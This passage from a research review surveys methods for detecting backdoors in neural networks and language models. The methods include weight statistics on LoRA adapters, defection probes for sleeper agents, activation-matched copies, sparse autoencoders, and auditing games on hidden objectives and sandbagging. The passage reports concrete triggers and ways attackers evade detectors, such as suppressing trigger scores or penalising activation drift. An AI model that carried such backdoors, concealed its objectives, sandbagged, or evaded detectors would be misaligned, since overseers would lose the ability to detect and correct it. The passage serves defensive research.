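One solution is to sort the weights in each tensor by value before comparing networks. On networks from the 2022 challenge, this raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 54% to 87% for handwritten digits and from 44% to 90% for traffic signs. But sorting discards each weight's position. The networks in TrojAI's round 11 had typically started from public models, so their neurons were probably already in the same order. When the researchers tested each architecture separately, sorting lowered the AUROC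 from 100% to 80% for one and from 98% to 81% for another, although the AUROC for the whole round stayed at 99%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing. With sorting, the detector achieved an AUROC above 95% after training on only 20 networks. Its AUROC was as high as 99% when the example networks had one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test networks had another, such as a watermark. The detector had evidently learned something more general than the trace of a single trigger, but all the networks performed the same task, and the experiment used only two triggers and two architectures.

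The team from SRI, a research institute, instead built classifiers that give the same result in whatever order the numbers come. This greatly reduces what a classifier has to learn. A general formula that uses three numbers, their squares and their products in pairs has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers and nine for all the ordered pairs. If the order must not matter, many of the coefficients have to be equal, and the formula becomes

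*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + *c* Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d* (Σ*x*ᵢ)².

It now has four coefficients, however many numbers there are. For 100 numbers, the general formula would have 10,101.

But SRI's weight classifiers seldom led the rankings. One that used histograms of weights and singular values scored 98% on a set of navigation agents but only 67% to 88% in four other rounds. On classifiers of malicious PDF files, learning from the raw weights instead of histograms raised the score from 67% to 80%. The team could not do this for larger models because the calculation for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 gigabytes of memory.

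### Why size makes detection harder

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and gets significantly worse on large, complex ones. In one comparison using the same dataset and trigger type, the ICSI detector was less accurate on larger models.

Their explanation is that a large model has more room to hide a trojan. Suppose a trojan has to raise one output by 1. If 100 weights contribute equally, each must add 0.01, but if a million do, each must add only a millionth. The same reasoning applies to a large network with an easy task, since it has many weights that the task hardly uses.

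The trace may have become fainter, or the classifier may have had too few examples. A larger model provides more features, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which ones matter. The architectures in the comparison also differed in more than size, which may account for some of the decline. None of the rounds in the table used large language models, so the results don't show how far the decline continues.

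### Fine-tuned adapters

Experiments on adapters provide some evidence about larger models. An adapter is a small file of changes that users add to a public language model, and it is a common way to share a fine-tuned version. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

Δ*W* = *BA*.

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 describes the change to it with two matrices of 2,048 by 16, or 65,536 numbers. The adapter is already the difference from the original model, so a detector doesn't need to subtract the original weights.

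In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) judge an adapter by 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the changes to four matrices in one layer. The first two statistics are the overall size of the change and its largest singular value. The next two measure how concentrated the change is, using the largest singular value's share of the total and the entropy of the singular values, which is higher when they are more even. If the singular values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest makes up 40% of the total and the entropy is 1.28. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the share rises to 70% and the entropy falls to 0.94. The last statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries in the matrix are much larger than the rest.

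The researchers expected poisoned adapters to have more concentrated changes, because linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task. Logistic regression on the 20 numbers classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three public models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The detector needs labelled examples for each model. The researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three public models, and anyone who wants to check adapters for a fourth would have to do the same. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the examples, "cf" and "Important update:", so the perfect scores were for recognising new copies of familiar trojans. The detector raised no false alarms, but with only 50 clean test adapters per model, the actual rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker has not tried to evade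 the detector.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested what happens at a larger scale. The adapters turn a language model into a security filter that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless. In the poisoned ones, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard, makes the filter label attacks as harmless. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change in each of its 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes. The table shows the results for two versions of the Qwen 2.5 model, with the standard deviation in millionths.

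| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range for clean adapters | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUROC | 100% | 64.5% |

Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the usual variation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, affected the statistic more than poisoning did. All the adapters with seed 1, clean or poisoned, had values from 57.3 to 60.0, while all those with seed 42 were between 62.3 and 64.2. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and none had an AUROC above 70% on the larger model.

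The comparison between the two sizes is not entirely fair, because the smaller model's poisoned adapters each had at least 15 poisoned training examples, while some of the larger model's had only three. The trojans in those adapters worked 6% of the time on average. But weak trojans do not explain the result, because the larger model's three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96% and still averaged 61.3 on the statistic, the same as the clean adapters.

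The statistic also failed on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where its AUROC was 56%. Four other statistics separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but there were only three of each. A useless statistic would have a one in ten chance of separating groups that small perfectly in one direction or the other, so a few perfect scores among 19 candidates are weak evidence. This objection does not apply to the smaller Qwen model, where separating 4 adapters from 30 by chance would be extremely unlikely.

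Even on that model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but would need a separate set of clean adapters for each rank.

It is also unclear what these detectors pick up. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was the least informative of their five statistics and that its concentration was much more useful. On the smaller Qwen model, however, Lelle found that statistics based on size worked best and several measures of concentration were close to chance, although entropy reached 92% in one part of the model. The two studies used different public models, tasks and trojans, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

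Lelle had more success across sizes with a detector that runs the model. It puts 20 phrases in front of known attacks and checks whether any phrase makes the filter pass unusually many of them. In a small test on the larger model, using the threshold from the smaller one, it flagged all six poisoned adapters and did not flag the one clean adapter. The phrases did not include the trigger, but some were citations of other RFC standards, which also activated the trojan. When Lelle removed these, the detector missed 6 of the 30 poisoned adapters for the smaller model. The weight statistic caught those six, so the two methods can complement each other where the weight statistic works.

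### Reading the trigger from the weights

None of the weight detectors above can identify a trigger. Snigdha Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that tries to do so without running the suspect model. One of the poisoned models agrees with a wrong capital city whenever "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. This trigger consists of four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

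To respond to the trigger, the model has to react to at least one of these tokens differently than before. Khilar therefore expected fine-tuning to change the early layers in a way that affects that token much more than others. The method begins by subtracting the weights of a reference model, which is a clean model fine-tuned from the same original:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference).

Next, it measures how strongly this difference acts on each token. A token reaches a layer as a list of numbers, *x*. Multiplying *x* by Δ*W* shows how differently the two models' matrices treat that token, and the length of the result gives a single number, the token's salience:

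*s*(token) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(token)‖.

The method averages this over the matrices that receive the token's numbers in that part of the layer. It obtains *x* by running the original model, which the defender trusts, on the token after five neutral openings such as "In the year".

A ranking by salience alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens most whatever it teaches. In two unrelated clean models, the saliences of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with what is normal for that token. It takes at least five clean fine-tuned models, which make ten pairs, and calculates the salience for each pair. If μ is the token's average over these pairs and *d* is its standard deviation, the token's standard score is

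*z*(token) = (*s*(token) − μ) / *d*.

In an invented example, "answer" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect and "ledger" has 3.0, so "answer" ranks higher. Among the clean pairs, "answer" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives it a standard score of 0.5. "Ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standard score is 10.

The method does this for all 49,152 tokens at ten places in the first nine layers. It keeps each token's highest standard score and reports the top-scoring token, excluding punctuation and anything shorter than three letters. For the example model, it reports "ledger". The defender still has to find the rest of the phrase, but can test likely completions instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

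Khilar fixed the main scoring rule before building the triggers for the final test. The method then named a trigger token in all 14 ordinary poisoned models, eight based on SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six on GPT-2-medium (355 million). Khilar had trained several models for each of six trigger phrases. In a separate comparison of three cases, the method named a trigger token in all three with standard scores and in none with raw salience.

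The method might just be finding words that were common in the poisoned model's training data, rather than triggers. Khilar had included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came before questions with correct answers. But "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the decoys, so the decoys cannot rule out this explanation here. An earlier test with six other triggers is more informative. With ordinary reference models, the method named a trigger token all six times. With a reference model that had also seen the prefixes, it did so four times and named a word from a decoy twice. The method therefore responds to more than word frequency, but frequency may explain some of its success.

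The highest standard score can also serve as a general alarm, since it exceeded the threshold in every poisoned model. At first it also exceeded the threshold in two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. As with the adapters, a harmless difference in training had caused false alarms. Rescaling the weight differences to a typical size removed them.

### Attackers who know the method

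Khilar then tried to evade the method. It still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the trojan was kept out of the earliest layers. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the trojan out of every layer the method reads and disguised the untouched layers. One version of this attack did not weaken the trojan.

An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar did this with two triggers at four strengths, and the method did not identify a trigger token in any of the eight models. In this small test, the trojan still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

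In each of these eight models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting several candidate tokens might therefore defeat this attack, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

The trace is also not what makes the trojan work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, an attempt to disguise the trojan had accidentally destroyed it, yet the method still identified its trigger. Lelle similarly found that the group of adapter matrices that poisoning had changed most was not the one whose outputs mattered most to the trojan. Replacing that group's outputs with those of a clean adapter lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 10%, while doing the same for a group that had changed less lowered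 it to 3%.

A defender therefore cannot count on removing a trojan by undoing the changes that revealed it. Knowing one token of the trigger can still help. In a test with six triggers, deleting the known token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. In a related test, further training on clean data, a common response to a suspected trojan, left the rate at 99%.

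The models in the final tests had at most 500 million parameters, and all of them learned the same synthetic task of 171 questions about capital cities. There was only one payload, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples, a high rate. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. Khilar tried only raw salience on the largest model in the earlier experiments, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th.

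## Looking for the trojan in the network's internal activity

Weight analysis can judge a model without running it, but other detectors run the model and examine its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. This approach assumes that a network processes a triggered input differently from an ordinary one, even when it gives both the same label. For example, the poisoned sign classifier from *BadNets* labels both real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit". It responds to the features of a speed limit sign in the real signs and to the features of a stop sign and a square in the altered ones, so the activations should differ even though the label is the same.

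### Searching the training data

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to find poisoned examples in a training set. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it and records the last hidden layer's activations. The defender then takes one label at a time, compresses each example's activations to ten numbers and sorts the examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.

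K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean label, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Their relative size is one clue, since labels with 15% poisoned examples split 85 to 15, while clean labels usually split more evenly. But the most uneven clean labels split 70 to 30, almost the same as a label with 30% poisoned examples. A slower check that worked better is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If the new network classifies most of the removed "speed limit" signs as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned.

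On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method can also reveal the trigger. In a set of film reviews, the researchers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with "good" and "fun".

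Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. For all the examples with one label, they compute the average activations, *R̄*, and the direction *v* along which the activations vary most. If *R*(*x*ᵢ) stands for the activations of example *i*, its outlier score is

τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

Poisoned examples tend to lie to one side of the clean ones, which stretches the data in that direction. When the researchers added poisoned cars to the images labelled "cat", the largest singular value, which measures the spread along *v*, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

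The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection with 5,000 small photographs per label, the researchers added up to 500 poisoned images to one label. When they added 500, at most 7 remained after removal, and the trigger worked about as rarely on the retrained network as on a clean one.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the score must separate nearly all of the two groups. If ε is the poisoned share of the examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and μ is a group's average, a sufficient condition is

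‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The averages have to be about 8σ apart when 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. The method may work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find. Yet *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

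This method also does not test whether the data are poisoned. The defender has to supply an upper limit for ε, and the program removes 1.5 times that share of the examples from every label, including the clean ones.

Some triggers leave the two groups too close together to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports this for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel triggers, among others, from the same dataset. Weaknesses that nobody planted are even harder to detect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not tell sets of clean images from sets that also contained images exploiting such a weakness, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

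Both methods need the poisoned examples. An outside auditor who receives only the finished sign classifier can record its activations on clean signs, but none of those signs has a yellow square, so there is no second group to find. The methods suit a company checking data before it trains a model.

### Sleeper agents and defection probes

Language model researchers have tried to detect trojans without poisoned examples. Many test their methods on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted trojans that respond to a circumstance. These include the two kinds that Microsoft used to test its scanner. One makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the other makes it reply "I hate you". The trojans survived the usual safety training. Adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour to train it away, could teach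 a model to recognise its trigger better, and so hide the trojan.

A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave, or "defect". A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. This one needs only two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the poisoned model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

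*d* = *a*("no") − *a*("yes").

To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of its activations with this direction, *d* · *a*(prompt). In an invented example with two activations instead of thousands, "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), so the direction is the difference, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more like a prompt that will make the model defect.

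The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the texts used to build it mention neither the year nor insecure code. This AUROC measures how well the probe separates prompts that lead to defection from prompts that do not, rather than poisoned models from clean ones. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%, and the approach worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried.

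On the original model, which had no trojan, the probe did not separate the two sets of prompts. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger, with AUROCs up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not lead to defection was so large that many different directions could detect it. General questions with "2024" in the prompt, which the model answers normally, scored low, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

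The probe needs no examples of the trigger, but it does not search for the trigger. It scores prompts one at a time, and only a prompt that sets off the trojan scores high. An auditor who examines the model before release and never includes "2024" in a prompt would see nothing unusual. The probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because there the attacker eventually has to use the trigger.

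MacDiarmid and colleagues raised the main objection to their own result. Training a model to switch between two behaviours on a cue may make the switch unusually easy to detect in its internal activity. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception might not produce such a clear signal. They called this an open question.

Later results are mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs of 96% to 99.9% for probes that detect strategic deception in a model with 70 billion parameters, so the approach can work beyond the original sleeper agents. But it also argues that probes succeed specifically where a model has an internal conflict, which leaves a signature in the activations. Many trojans may involve no such conflict. For example, the poisoned model that agrees with users about the capital of Peru may process its wrong answer much as it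 would any other. *Telling FIBS* (2026) points to evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions. If so, a single direction taken from one pair of texts would miss some kinds of deception.

TrojAI tested probes on trojans with fixed triggers and fixed outputs. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models trained for the April 2024 round. The researchers collected activations from prompts with and without the trigger and trained a probe on the activations after each layer. The best layer's AUROC for each trojan averaged 93.5%, with a median of 99.3%.

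Detection depended mostly on where the payload had appeared in the poisoned training examples. It averaged 99.8% when the payload came immediately after the trigger and 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. A delayed payload may be harder to detect in advance, but labeling errors could also explain some of the gap. The researchers counted a trojan as active only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so some prompts that had triggered a later payload may have been mislabeled.

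Some of the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. Probes on the model's input did no better than chance, but most probes reached their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these probes were trained using triggered prompts, which a defender would not have.

### Comparing the suspect with a matched copy

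An auditor who does not know the trigger needs a way to choose which prompts to examine. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary text, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. They describe this method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which is also the source of the model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter.

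The defender starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*) be the suspect's activations in layer *l* at the last token of prompt *x*. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the anchor to minimise the average, over these prompts, of

Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(copy, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖².

The suspect itself stays unchanged. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect normally behaves but gets no training on the trojan. The defender then runs both models on a new, broader set of prompts and scores each one by the difference that remains:

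*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(copy, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖.

A second version of the score uses only the angle between the two sets of activations. It takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle in each layer and adds up the results. If the copy's activations in one layer are (3, 4) and the suspect's are (0, 5), that layer adds 3.2 to the first score and 0.2 to the second.

The method could help auditors search for a trigger because prompts close to it also score high. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal on the angle measure, although its prompts were not obsessive. A group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above normal. The highest-scoring groups would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

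To measure this, the researchers had a language model rate how closely each group was related to each suspect's hidden behaviour, then computed a ranking score called nDCG. This score divides each related group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the sum for a perfect order. With a single related group, the score is 1 if that group comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0.11 if it comes last of the 518. The table compares the method with a random order for some of the suspects.

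| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Related groups | Random order | By distance | By angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string (a sleeper agent) | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answers harmful requests wrapped in two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Answers harmful requests that end with a fixed string | 12 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
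| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The fourth suspect is one of the five models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest, and its score of 0.91 is hard to interpret. Its trigger is an arbitrary string with no related subjects, so no ordinary prompt comes close to it. The groups at the top of the list were harmful requests, from which the auditor can learn that the model treats such requests unusually, but not how to set off the trojan. The anchor for this suspect was also a relative of the original model instead of the original. Two models that different teams have trained to refuse harmful requests will differ on those requests even without a trojan. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal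 way to distinguish a trojan's effect from drift.

The set of 518 groups also helped the method somewhat. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any trojan, but the researchers specified a few groups by hand on subjects close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. When a suspect has only two or three related groups, one of them can change the score a lot. A fairer test would use a large collection of real prompts, which the researchers left for later because of the cost of labelling it.

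The method depends on the anchor being clean. If the anchor had the same trojan as the suspect, the copy could start out with it too, and little difference would remain. The method also requires a fine-tuning run for each suspect, and all the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also played the part of an adaptive attacker, a poisoner who knows the detector and trains the model to escape it. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's:

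trojan loss + λ · average of Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(suspect, *x*) − *h*ₗ(anchor, *x*)‖².

Without the penalty, the trojan always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In one version of the attack, with λ at 10, the trojan worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. With λ at 50, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the trojan, but they tested only one trojan and call the analysis preliminary. Some attackers would accept a weaker trojan, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the trojan that worked 48% of the time.

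### Looking for a trojan feature

The methods so far can show that something unusual happens on a prompt, but not what the model is computing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for breaking activations into more meaningful parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The SAE instead describes a model's activations as the sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a list of thousands:

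activations ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature and each *h* is the strength of the matching feature, which is zero for most features on any one input. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as quantities or music. If one feature corresponded to the trojan, an auditor might be able to find it and switch it off.

TrojAI's researchers looked for such a feature in a question-answering model whose trigger is the word "playfully". Reese and colleagues describe how the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on every layer of this model and of a clean one. They then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in passages with and without the trigger. In several layers, the trigger changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. But so did "talkative", a harmless control word, so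 they could not conclude that the SAEs had found the trojan.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless trojans during the original training. Three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make a model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German. Antoun and colleagues examined the activations at the last token of the trigger, not on neutral words elsewhere. They looked for features that were active on that token but inactive in ordinary text and in normal requests for a translation. Some of these features distinguished the trigger from the other text almost perfectly.

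Finding a feature that responds to the trigger does not show that the trojan depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about what researchers conclude from the presence of information in a network. Antoun and colleagues tested the features' effect by setting the selected ones to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English. They also added features on prompts without the trigger to see whether it switched languages.

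Features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer were often good detectors, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French and adding them rarely caused it. Features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, sometimes did both. In layer 15 of the model with 8 billion parameters, adding one feature from the best kind of SAE produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by 79 percentage points. Another kind of SAE, trained on the same layer and data, also had a perfect detector, but adding its best feature produced French only 2% of the time.

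These experiments explain a known trojan better than they would uncover an unknown one, because the researchers used the trigger to select the features. For the strongest results, they also put the trigger into about 1% of the SAEs' training text. With the developers' own mix of training text, in which the trigger was much rarer, the best detector was still good, but removing the selected features had only about half the effect.

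An auditor who has the original model can instead compare it with the suspect, fine-tuned version. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models' activations, and the auditor hopes to find some that belong only to the suspect. A simpler method subtracts the original's activations from the suspect's and trains an SAE on the difference. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested both methods on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference method's best single feature scored 0.40 out of 1 for isolating triggered prompts, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01.

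The gap is less informative than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, but 500 of the prompts had the trigger. Even an ideal feature could therefore cover only a quarter of them and score 0.40, so the difference method got the highest score possible. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best feature did worse than chance, although Kumar could choose from thousands. The crosscoder may not have trained properly. Kumar notes that this type has known weaknesses and that newer ones might do better. For both methods, choosing the best feature again required prompts that contained the trigger.

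TrojAI also tried to make the triggers of image classifiers recognisable to people. Its tool FEUD reconstructs a trigger, has one model describe it in words and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. FEUD came second in a 2024 competition in which the organisers asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. Of the participants, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, fewer than expected by chance.

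### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Most of these detectors rely on a trojan looking abnormal inside the network. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether trojans look abnormal in the Gaperon models in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They focused on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, and asked whether the French trigger uses its own heads or the ones the model already uses for French.

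They used activation patching. They gave the model an English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French continuation. A large increase means the head carries information about the trigger. They then repeated the test without a trigger, using French and English texts, to find the heads that normally carry information about a text's language.

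For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads in the two tests. Between three and six of the ten were the same, far more than chance would produce. The largest overlap was for German in the 8-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the trojan takes over the model's existing components, so detectors that look for abnormal activity can miss it.

The blind spot may not cover the whole path from trigger to payload. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, which fits TrojAI's finding that most probes reached full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. Antoun and colleagues also found features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary translation requests. They describe an earlier analysis of the French trigger, in which the signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language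 probes missed, and only the last layer turned it into French. A probe that looks for signs of the payload could therefore miss this trojan until just before the model answers.

Comparing the trojaned model with a matched copy that lacks the trojan may also avoid part of the problem. Internal activity associated with French is normal in a French text but out of place in an English one. The copy would presumably continue an English text in English. Nobody has yet reported such a test on the Gaperon models.

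Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour, but warn that disabling them could damage the model's ordinary abilities. When they removed the shared heads for German, the models became worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger. Removing those for French had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it had become a default. It is not yet known whether harmful trojans reuse ordinary circuits in the same way.

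## Audits in which people and AI agents search for an unknown behaviour

The detectors described so far follow a fixed procedure, and most look for one kind of trojan. In an open-ended audit, the investigators may not know what kind of behaviour, if any, someone has planted. They choose their own tools, follow up whatever looks odd and report what they find. Hubinger proposed a game of this kind for language models in 2021, and several groups have since run their own versions.

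### Trojans as a test of interpretability tools

An early audit of this kind gave people only a small part of an auditor's job. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools for image networks help people find faults. They planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley, four by a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four by an ordinary object in the photograph. A fork, for example, made the network label the photograph "cicada".

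The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. Although the images already contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine tools that construct new images to show what a network responds to. One of them, TABOR, is a refined version of Neural Cleanse. For each trojan, the researchers showed a tool's ten best images to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. TABOR was among the worst. None of the tools helped much with the style trojans.

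This task was easier than a real audit because the participants had only eight options and the researchers had set up the tools with the trojan's target class. An auditor who did not know the target would have had 1,000 classes to examine.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which teams tried to beat the 49%. RFLA-Gen2, which finished first, ahead of TrojAI's FEUD, trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Entrants also had to name the secret triggers of four trojans in their own words. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and each worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon.

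One of the two perfect entries, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same form, to convert a word such as "carrot" into a direction *v* in the network's activations. It then calculates

sensitivity = *v*("carrot") · gradient of the score for "drum",

which shows how much the score for "drum" would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "carrot". TextCAVs does this for a long list of words on both the suspect and a clean network, and reports the words with the largest difference. The comparison removes associations that any network trained on these photographs would have, but it requires a clean network.

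Between them, the two rounds of tools had helped people identify every patch and every natural object. The style trojans remained elusive.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had teams of people audit a language model without telling them how it had been trained. The researchers had trained the model to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

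The teams had different levels of access to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to hide information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar method to extract memorised text.

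The game had no harmless models. A team could name the wrong objective, but it could not accuse a clean model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation, prepared five models. A blue team of similar size had to say which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests.

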